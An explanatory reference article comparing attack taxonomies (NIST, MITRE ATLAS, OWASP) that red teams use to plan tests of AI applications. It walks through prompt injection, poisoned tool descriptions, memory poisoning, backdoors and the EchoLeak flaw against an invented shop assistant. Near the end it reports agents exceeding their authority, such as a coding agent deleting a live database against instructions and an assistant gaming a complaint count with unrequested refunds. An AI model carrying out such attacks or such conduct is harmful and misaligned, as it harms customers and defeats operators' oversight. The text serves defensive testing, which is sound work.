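# Attack taxonomies for AI systems and how red teams use them to plan test coverage

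## AI applications, their attackers and red teams

An attack taxonomy for AI systems classifies the ways an attacker can make a system do what it should not, such as leak data or pay out money. Its main users are red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. No team can try every attack, so it needs a way to see which kinds it has tried and which it has left out. The systems covered here are AI applications, each made up of a language model and the instructions, data sources, tools, memory and permissions that a company has put around it. Those surrounding parts heavily affect what an attacker can achieve.

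### The parts of an AI application

The running example is an invented online shop with a support assistant. Customers chat with the assistant on the shop's website or email it, sometimes attaching a photo of a damaged item. The assistant searches the shop's help articles, looks up orders, issues refunds up to a set limit and keeps notes on customers for the next time they write. It is an ordinary product, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, gives a customer service chatbot for an e-commerce site as its example of an application that outside developers build.

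The language model is at the centre of an AI application. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or, in many models, pieces of images and sound), and computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes the input as a token buffer of fixed capacity and notes that nothing is verified between one token and the next. The context is everything in the buffer when the model responds.

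The shop's context has several sources. The system prompt holds the operator's instructions, such as to stay polite and never reveal one customer's details to another. The user message is whatever the customer types. Retrieved documents, here the help articles, are passages that a search step finds and adds to the context when a question comes in. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. Memory is text that the application saved in earlier sessions, here its notes on customers. The context also includes emails and photos for the model to work on.

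Tools are programs that the model can call, like the order lookup and the refund service. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back into the context as more text. Permissions determine what a tool may do when called, such as whose orders the lookup returns and how large a refund the payment service accepts. It matters a great deal where a permission is enforced. No wording in an email can raise a refund limit that the payment service enforces, but a limit stated only in the system prompt holds only as long as the model follows it.

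An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on their results. The support assistant works as an agent when it receives an email about a broken kettle, inspects the photo, finds the order, checks the returns policy and refunds the customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the model's output triggers actions whose results return as context, so hostile text the agent reads at one step can redirect later steps.

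### One sequence of text

The shop's instructions, the customer's question and a stranger's email all reach the model in the same sequence. Software tags each stretch as system, user or tool text, but the tags are also part of the input. Attackers have long used web forms to insert commands into database queries, and programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's content as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next token and don't separate instructions from data, and that a complete fix may never be found.

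Developers have instead tried to train models to prioritize instructions by their source. The *Model Spec* gives the highest authority to a few fixed root rules, followed in order by system messages from OpenAI, the developer who built the application, the user, and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. The shop's assistant should therefore follow the shop's instructions over the customer's, and the customer's over any in a web page or help article.

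*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the ranking as a procedure. It starts with every response the model could give and goes down the ranks, keeping only the responses that also satisfy each rank's instructions. If a rank's instructions would leave no responses, they are ignored. A customer can therefore get an answer in French, which is compatible with the shop's rules, but not a refund of twice the limit.

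The procedure is exact, but no part of the model executes it. Training only makes the model tend to behave as if the procedure applied, and OpenAI said in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect the specification. Guo and colleagues measured how far extra training helps. They fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions, and its average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves a failure in roughly one case in eight.

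Part of the explanation may lie in how models represent the source of a text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which role tag surrounds a passage. They trained the probes on identical text inside different tags, so the probes could not rely on style. When they then put a whole conversation inside user tags, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. Style, which an attacker can control, therefore seems to influence the model more than the tags the developer sets. The detailed case study covers one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the probes' measure of role confusion also predicted attack success elsewhere. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success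 rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A model also cannot disregard every instruction in low-ranked text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that the same tool message can be plain data under one request and carry a directive under another. The shop's assistant, for example, should act on an email that asks for a refund, within the shop's rules, but not on one that asks for someone else's address.

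Prompt injection is attacker text that a model follows against the instructions of its operator or user. In direct injection, the attacker enters the text as the user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content that the system reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve them. A jailbreak tries to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The two overlap, but tricking a support bot into recommending a competitor is only prompt injection, because it breaks the operator's rules without getting around the model's safety training.

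### Four attackers

Sorting attackers by what they control is useful because that control determines which parts of the application they can reach. Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish between the ability to query a system, control of the resources it reads, control of the model and control of its training data.

The user controls the chat messages and, in the shop's case, the emails and photos sent with a complaint. A dishonest customer may want to get a refund they are not owed or see other people's orders. This attacker sees each answer and can reword the request and try again. The user also has legitimate authority because the assistant exists to do what customers ask, so a hostile request differs from a normal one only in what it asks for.

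An outsider has no session with the assistant but can plant content for it to read later, for instance on a web page or in a message to the support address. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the victim clicking anything. It also reports a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, and a 32% rise in malicious ones that Google measured between November 2025 and February 2026. That is about one injection per 100,000 addresses, so an agent that browses at random would rarely meet one. This rarity doesn't protect a shop with a public email address, since anyone can write to it.

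A supplier provides a tool or the model. If the shop installs a parcel-tracking plugin, the plugin's maker controls its code, its results and the description of when the model should use it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, such descriptions are untrusted by default. A model supplier can build in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen word or phrase appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a buyer cannot count on removing one by training the model further.

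The fourth attacker holds stolen credentials: a customer's password, an employee's login or the access key that a tool uses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security adage that "real hackers don't break in, they log in" to argue that attackers prefer simple methods. The adage fits AI applications well, because someone logged in as a customer can ask for that customer's order history in ordinary words. The request comes with the right authority and only the person making it is wrong, so the model has no reason to refuse. Training the model to rank instructions better therefore does not prevent this attack.

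### What a red team does

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, records its operations. Each record has five headings: the system, the actor the team imitates, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. In the paper's example, the system is an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on what the link does to the person who clicks it.

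To plan tests, the Microsoft team starts from real-world impacts that matter and works back to the paths that lead to them. For the shop, one such impact is money leaving the account without a valid claim, so the team would ask which of the four attackers could cause that, and through which components. The paths often cross several components, and testing the model alone would have missed most of the chain in one of the team's operations. The team first got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions, then used an injection to make it write a script that called them, and finally ran the script to extract private data.

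Unlike a red team exercise, a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of a system. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, it can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Its attacks also don't respond to the defence, so it doesn't test a system against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the target responds.

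Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods tuned to each one. The original evaluations had found attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that rely on how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text, a benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how often a typical criminal could defeat them.

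Recurring competitions are meant to keep some of the comparability of a benchmark while renewing the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

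### What attack success rate counts

The usual result of such tests is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts, but they found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looks seventeen times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but only about three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The rate per attempt gives some indication of the effort an attacker needs, while the rate per scenario shows how many of the tested situations have an opening at all.

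Repeated tries make an attack more likely to succeed. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published study that credited one jailbreak method with a success rate of 89% and a rival with 31%. These rates were not comparable, because the first was based on 392 responses per request and the second on one. With a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

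Extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate can also overstate the risk, because real attempts are not independent. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July 2026, in which attacks on GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts about 38% for 15 attempts. This is probably because some targets are almost immune and others are easily compromised. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, which should be compared with GPT 5.6 Sol's 20.0%, not its 3.1%.

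A person or program must also judge whether each attack succeeded, and can make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported success rate as the share of true successes that the judge recognises times the true success rate, plus the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes times the true failure rate. If half of all attacks truly work, a judge that recognises 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes will report a 60% success rate. In their example, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

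The definition of success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Most of the Gray Swan scenarios required the agent both to take the harmful action and to hide it from the user in its final reply, so an agent that took the action and then admitted it counted as having withstood the attack. On the other hand, participants could see the preceding conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which few real outsiders would. For the shop's assistant, reviewers can easily check the payment log for an improper refund, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a chatty reply revealed too much about another customer.

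## What published taxonomies classify by

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried, and red teams often use a published scheme to choose them. The best-known schemes sort attacks by different properties, so each classifies the same attack differently. Suppose a stranger emails the online shop, and text hidden in the message makes the support assistant reply with another customer's address. NIST's taxonomy classifies this as a breach of privacy. The catalogue of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes it as a series of steps, and the lists of the security foundation OWASP divide it into several risks.

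### Sorting by the attacker's objective

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. They first divide systems into predictive AI, which labels or scores its input, as a spam filter does, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each type, the index groups attacks by the attacker's objective. An availability attack stops a system from working properly, an integrity attack makes it produce wrong results, and a privacy attack gets it to reveal information. Generative AI has a further heading for misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on how the system may be used. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which is an exception because it describes where an attack comes from rather than what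 the attacker wants.

The generative part of the index lists 13 attack types on 20 lines because several types appear under more than one objective. Prompt injection appears under all four, and indirect prompt injection, which has its own entry, appears under all except misuse. This repetition helps teams plan further tests. The shop's hostile email is indirect prompt injection under privacy, and a team that has tested it can see from the index that it still needs to test whether an email could make the assistant pay a wrong refund (integrity) or stop it from working (availability). The life-cycle stage adds attacks that happened before the shop bought the model, such as poisoned training data, which testers are unlikely to discover by typing into the chat window.

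The index is less useful for agents. Nine of the 13 types come under privacy, with separate entries for extracting the prompt, extracting data and leaking what other users typed. No entry specifically covers misusing a tool. The closest, compromising connected resources, is also under privacy, so an improper refund has to go under integrity, the same category as a wrong sentence in a summary. The document's section on agent security is less than a page long.

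Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. They also leave out failures that no attacker causes, such as ordinary inaccuracy. A red team can therefore use the taxonomy to check that it has considered every objective, but it needs another basis for setting priorities.

### Sorting by the attacker's steps

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of how attackers operate against AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage of an operation, such as gaining a first foothold or getting stolen data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, of which 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK and two, AI model access and AI attack staging, exist only in ATLAS. Model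 access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to simply using a product that contains it, so every customer who opens the shop's chat window has the weakest form. Attack staging is preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

In these terms, the email attack on the shop has four stages. The attacker finds out what kind of assistant the shop runs (reconnaissance), prepares the message (staging), gets it into the context (initial access) and receives the address in the reply (exfiltration). A red team can record how far each attempt got, which is more informative than pass or fail. If the assistant follows the hidden text but a filter blocks the outgoing reply, the shop knows it depends on the filter alone.

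ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The lowest grade is Feasible, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The names of the higher grades, Demonstrated and Realized, suggest demonstrations on realistic systems and use by real attackers. A technique and its sub-techniques can have different grades. In release 2026.07, searching open technical databases for information about a target is Demonstrated, but searching technical blogs, one of its sub-techniques, is Feasible. Each technique also has a tag for the systems it applies to: predictive, generative or agentic AI, or a company's ordinary IT.

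With a week for testing, the shop's red team could filter for Realized techniques that apply to generative or agentic AI and test those first. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the maturity filter as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The filter is a reasonable starting point, but the maturity grade reflects what somebody has documented anywhere, not how difficult the technique would be against a particular application. A technique documented only in a research paper may work on the shop's assistant at the first attempt.

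The catalogue grows quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page from a security training company, gives about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Much of the new material concerns agents and language models, and MITRE has moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter report. A red team that had tried 33 techniques would have covered half of the September list but only about a third of the May one. The percentage of ATLAS techniques a team has tried is therefore meaningful only if the release is also given.

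Even with the release number, such a share is hard to interpret because the techniques differ so much in kind. Reading preprints about a company's research and collecting public datasets both count as sub-techniques, but they happen outside the application, where the shop can neither observe nor prevent them. A test of the support assistant cannot usefully cover them, and a team that counted them as gaps would make its testing look worse than it is.

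### Ranking risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks. It has two such lists for AI. The newer one, from August 2026, is the third version of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide that explains each risk and gives attack scenarios and mitigations. The ranking is based mostly on practitioners' votes, with recorded incidents given a quarter of the weight.

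Prompt injection is first, and the entry now includes instructions hidden in images or audio. Sensitive information disclosure is second. Excessive agency, which means that a model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, is third. Supply chain risks are fourth and include tampered models and training data from outside. Data and model poisoning is fifth. Unbounded consumption is sixth and covers requests that run up costs, overload the service or copy the model through mass querying. Misinformation is seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as wrong or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent.

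The last three entries concern particular parts of an application. The eighth, hidden context exposure, is the leaking of text in the model's input that users should not see. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives system prompts, tool descriptions and policy information as examples, and relays OWASP's advice to assume that attackers can find all of it. The ninth is vector and embedding weaknesses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and applications search stored embeddings to find relevant documents. If an application doesn't keep customers' embeddings properly separated, one customer can sometimes infer what is in another's files. The tenth, improper output handling, occurs when other software uses the model's output without checking it.

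These entries describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a mechanism, disclosure is an effect, and excessive agency is a design fault that does no harm until something triggers it. The shop's email counts as prompt injection because the assistant followed a stranger's text, and as disclosure because an address leaked. It also counts as excessive agency if the order lookup returned records that the assistant had no need to see. One attack can therefore cover three of the ten entries, so a team that reports "eight of ten risks tested" may have tried very few different attacks. The overlap does help with repairs, since each of the three entries suggests a different fix. The ranking reflects the average concerns of many organisations, but a shop whose assistant can pay out money has good reason to put excessive agency first.

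The older list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dates from December 2025. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the leaders of the LLM list draw the line between the two lists where a model stops being a component and becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The shop's assistant meets all of these conditions, but the LLM list still applies to it. That list includes excessive agency, with a cross-reference to the agentic list.

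The agentic list starts with agent goal hijack, in which hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do. The next entries are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, and memory and context poisoning. It then lists insecure inter-agent communication, which covers forged messages, and cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines. The last two entries are human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful, and rogue agents, which conceal their behaviour or pursue their own aims.

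*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes its ten entries as lived experience rather than theory. It names an incident for six of them, including EchoLeak for goal hijack, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of trust. That doesn't make these four unimportant, but a team that wants a documented case to imitate will find one more easily for the other six.

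The entries mostly describe what happens to the agent and rarely how the attacker got in. Prompt injection is a single entry on the LLM list, but Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP maps it to six of the ten agentic categories. If the shop's red team found a problem in each of those six categories, it might have found six separate faults or the same unguarded inbox six times. The team could tell which only by recording the entry point, which neither list requires.

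Rogue agents and misinformation don't require an attacker, so a red team that only imitates hostile people would probably never trigger them. Testing for them means giving the application ordinary work, such as a hundred routine refund requests, and looking for wrong actions.

The following table compares the four schemes.

| Scheme | Question it answers | Unit | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
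| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | What does the attacker want to break? | Attack type, listed by objective | March 2025 | 13 types for generative AI, 15 for predictive AI |
| ATLAS, by MITRE | What does the attacker do at each stage, and how strong is the evidence? | Technique | Release 2026.07 | 16 tactics; about 101 techniques in the May release |
| LLM Top 10, by OWASP | Which risks matter most where the model is a component? | Risk | August 2026 | 10 |
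| Agentic Top 10, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Which risks matter most where the model acts? | Risk | December 2025 | 10 |

Microsoft's taxonomy lists failure modes of agentic systems, meaning the ways they can go wrong, and the company added seven in June 2026. A tester can use the list to check whether each failure could happen in the shop. It is less helpful for deciding how to cause a failure, since several different attacks may lead to the same one. Cisco's framework combines security and safety, which many organisations give to separate teams, one protecting systems from intruders and the other preventing harmful content. An email that makes the shop's assistant abuse a customer concerns both teams, and a joint scheme has one place for it. However, a total count of findings under such a scheme combines problems that different people have to fix.

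### How far the schemes can be combined

Teams can use several schemes to make up for the gaps in any one, and publishers make this easier by supplying tables that map one scheme to another. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, two NIST documents and the agentic list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, notes that the appendix gives the exact version of each framework, so the references stay correct when a framework changes. Such a table helps a team describe a finding in terms an auditor or customer uses, but it can't show that a test under one scheme counts as a test under another. For example, prompt injection corresponds to six agentic categories, but trying one injection doesn't test all six.

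Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels with PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injection. PIAtlas has six classes based only on construction, meaning how the injected text is built, regardless of what it asks for or how it reaches the model. They found construction scattered across categories based on other criteria in the earlier schemes, which variously start from the way the text is delivered, the stage of the attack, the attacker's access to the model or the kind of damage. In their view, the NIST, MITRE and OWASP standards have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

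A team that merged all 44 lists into one spreadsheet would therefore list "arrives by email", "steals data" and "imitates a system message" in the same column, although a single attack can do all three. The number of rows ticked would depend mainly on how finely each list divided its subject. Collections of test attacks have the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of categories. Some only mark a text as an attack or not, while others attach free-form descriptions of the technique.

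The comparison measures only how far each scheme is from the criterion that Damianakis and Psounis chose, so categories that rest on other criteria are not mistakes, and a defender has good reasons to care about those criteria. PIAtlas leaves out delivery, the attacker's goal and the method of finding the attack by design. It puts the same trick in the same class whether a customer types it into the chat or a supplier plants it in a tool description. MCP servers and an agent's memory count as new channels for familiar constructions. This helps a team check whether its attack texts are varied or only reworded. But the shop's red team could try all six classes in the chat window and never send the assistant an email. It would also miss images altered to mislead a model without containing any readable instruction, because the scheme doesn't cover them.

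Agreement between schemes is also weaker evidence of completeness than their number suggests, because the same people contribute to several of them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, among the expert reviewers of the agentic list, along with two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team. They also report that Microsoft's list of failure modes refers to an earlier OWASP document on agentic threats. Shared experts help keep the vocabulary consistent, but they can also overlook the same attacks in each scheme they work on.

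One way to look for such blind spots is to check the schemes against a separate list of threats. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) does this for systems in which several agents work together. The team wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then had generative AI go through it component by component and propose threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with a certificate in agentic AI did an initial review, and the team then revised or removed candidates that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope. The final taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories, such as memory poisoning, identity and provenance, and workflow architecture. The team scored 16 frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale.

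Average scores were lowest for data leakage and non-determinism, here meaning that the same agents may plan differently from one run to the next, so a test passed once may fail the next time. Nguyen and colleagues also identified five threats that none of the 16 frameworks covered. These results are a useful list of questions but a weak ranking of frameworks, because the prompts required the AI to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, to avoid repeating what NIST's publications cover. A taxonomy such as NIST's therefore had little chance of a high score, however well it serves its own purpose.

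A gap in coverage also means less because AI generated the list. A threat is on the list because a model could describe it and it passed review, which is a lower standard than even the Feasible grade in ATLAS. The team sorts threats by whether attackers already use them, someone has demonstrated or argued for them, or they are only emerging, but it was still searching the literature for each one when the study appeared. The shop runs a single assistant, so most of the 193 threats would become relevant only if it added a second agent, such as one that checks refunds before they go out.

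## The categories and the rules for assigning an attack

Informal lists of AI attacks mix different kinds of categories, as the OWASP lists do. A typical list has eight headings: instruction, data and retrieval, tool, agent, identity, multimodal, disclosure and availability. Testers know these terms and can plan with them, but "multimodal" is a route into the application, "identity" is a component and "availability" is an effect.

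The problem is older than language models. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) reviewed the attack lists of their time, including one with 24 terms. The terms overlapped. A virus, for example, can contain a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when some condition is met. They argued that even a list of terms that didn't overlap would have failed, because attackers combine several methods.

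### Eight working definitions

The eight headings need definitions that settle the overlaps between them. The definitions below were written for this reference and do not come from any standard. The first six are each based on a trust assumption, which is something the application relies on being true, and an attack step belongs to the category whose assumption it breaks. The last two are each based on a harm.

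| Category | What defines it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Failed assumption: authorised instructions prevail over other text | A customer's message talks the assistant out of a rule in its system prompt |
| Data and retrieval | Failed assumption: stored content is sound | Someone edits a help article to give a false returns period |
| Tool | Failed assumption: tools are what their descriptions say | The parcel-tracking plugin secretly copies every order to its maker |
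| Agent | Failed assumption: the agent's goal and working state stay intact | A false entry in the assistant's own notes makes it skip a check |
| Identity | Failed assumption: each request carries the right party's authority | Someone with a stolen password asks for the account holder's orders |
| Multimodal | Failed assumption: people and filters perceive what the model perceives | Staff overlook faint writing in a photo that the model can read |
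| Disclosure | Effect: information reaches someone with no right to it | A stranger receives a customer's address |
| Availability | Effect: the application becomes slow, costly or unusable | A flood of long questions uses up the month's budget |

Some of the names describe their categories only loosely. Plain text in a colour that matches the background counts as multimodal, because a person looking at the page misses what the model reads. A data attack needs no hostile instruction, since the false returns period would mislead even a model that never followed a stranger's instructions. The assistant's notes could count as stored content or as working state, so the boundary has to be chosen. Notes that the agent writes for itself belong to the agent category, and content that others supply for it to look up belongs to data and retrieval.

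The list includes two effect categories because some attacks break none of the six assumptions. In the flood of long questions, each question may come from a real customer and get a proper answer, but the shop still runs out of money. The list has no category for an unauthorised action, such as an improper refund, so a team has to note that harm separately.

### Steps and fields

Howard and Longstaff define an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorised result. Each step, at which some component does what it should not, should therefore get one category, rather than the attack as a whole. Damianakis and Psounis apply the same approach to smaller units, labelling the shortest stretch of injected text that changes one thing about an instruction, such as its apparent source. They compare this to the periodic table, where each element has one place even though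 a molecule can combine several elements.

For each step, the tester also records the entry point, the mechanism and the effect in separate fields. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, classified an intrusion's technique separately from its result. Simmons, Ellis and Shiva describe a later scheme by Hansman and Hunt with four dimensions: the route of the attack, its target, the vulnerability and the effect. Hansman and Hunt still had trouble with blended attacks, which combine several methods. Because a blended attack can have several entries in the same field, separate fields alone don't solve this problem, but splitting the attack into steps first usually does.

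When two assumptions seem to fail at once, the tester can ask which of them would have stopped the attack if it had held. If either would have, the tester should split the step in two. Disclosure and availability apply only to the step where the harm occurs, so a leak at the end of an attack doesn't put every earlier step in the disclosure category.

### EchoLeak step by step

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), shows how the rules work on a real case. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email and their company's files. An attacker had only to email an employee and wait for that employee to ask Copilot a question. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The flaw became public in June, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). *Compositional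 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

| Step | Entry point | Mechanism | Effect | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee's inbox | Copilot's search treats a stranger's email as a source alongside internal documents | Hostile text enters the context | Data and retrieval |
| 2 | Retrieved email | The model follows the email's text as an instruction | The model works towards the attacker's goal | Instruction |
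| 3 | Employee's access rights | Copilot uses those rights on behalf of the sender, who has none | The reply contains confidential material | Identity |
| 4 | Displayed reply | Displaying the reply triggers an outgoing request | The material reaches the attacker | Disclosure |

The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The filter received the same text as the model and misclassified it, so this is not a multimodal failure. The identity label for step 3 agrees with the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), which compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch protected material for it.

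The label for step 4 is the least informative of the four. Copilot's interface acted on the model's output without checking it enough, and none of the six assumptions describes that design fault, so only the mechanism field records it.

Other people classified the same attack differently. Ravia assigned it to three OWASP risks and called indirect prompt injection the best single match. Reddy and Gujral divided it into six steps and classified them under five entries from OWASP's 2023 list, with the retrieval of the email under excessive agency. Ravia gives entry numbers without an edition, and the numbering has changed. The second entry was insecure output handling in 2023 and is sensitive information disclosure in 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the severity scores also differ, with Microsoft rating the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rating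 it 7.5.

The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail. As with EchoLeak, the attack entered through an email and leaked data, but the instructions were invisible to a person reading the message. ShadowLeak therefore has a multimodal step that EchoLeak lacks. A team that labelled both as "email data theft" would miss this difference and the need to test whether the application shows people everything the model reads.

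Testers can also test each step separately. For example, they can assume that step 2 has succeeded, put confidential text into a reply by hand and check whether the interface leaks it. The result does not depend on whether the current model resists injections. Reddy and Gujral also propose repairs for different steps. The repairs would firmly separate outside content for the first two, tighten access rights for the third and limit outgoing requests for the last.

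### Four hard cases

The first case is a photo of a broken kettle with a faint written instruction for the assistant to refund twice the price. If the shop's filter checks only typed text and staff overlook the writing, the multimodal assumption has failed. The model then follows the instruction, which is an instruction step. If the shop extracts the words from every photo and passes them through the filter, people and filters have the same information as the model, and only the instruction step remains.

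An attack through a poisoned tool description starts as a tool attack, although it may look like an instruction attack because the description is text. Suppose the maker of the parcel-tracking plugin writes a description that tells the model to send the customer's phone number with each call, which tracking doesn't require. The first step is a tool attack because the shop installed the plugin on the assumption that its description was honest. The model then obeys the description, which is an instruction step, and the maker receives the number, which is disclosure. If the plugin instead works as described but passes on a hostile comment from a courier's web page, the attack starts with the instruction step, and the tool result is its entry point.

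The third case takes place over two sessions. A stranger's email makes the assistant save a note saying that a certain customer can get refunds without a photo. Saving the note is an instruction step. Weeks later the assistant reads the note and pays a refund, which is an agent step because its working state was false. By then the email may be gone. A tester who examines only the session with the wrong payment would see an assistant correctly following its notes, so the record should include both steps.

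An agent may also drift without an attacker. Suppose the shop asks its assistant to reduce the number of open complaints, and after a long run of cases it starts closing them with refunds that nobody requested. The agent assumption has failed, but Howard and Longstaff count only intentional steps as an attack. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which presents the second version of the company's framework, makes a similar distinction. Goal hijacking requires direction from an outside source, such as a user, a tool result or a poisoned document. A separate group covers agents that exceed their authority, change goals by themselves or game the measure of their success. Cisco's example of exceeded authority is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing.

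The distinction matters for repairs because a better email filter won't fix drift. It can be hard to make because Cisco's test is whether there is an identifiable outside instruction, and investigators with incomplete logs may miss one. A careful investigator would record the case under "agent", enter "none found" as the entry point and leave it out of the attack success rate.

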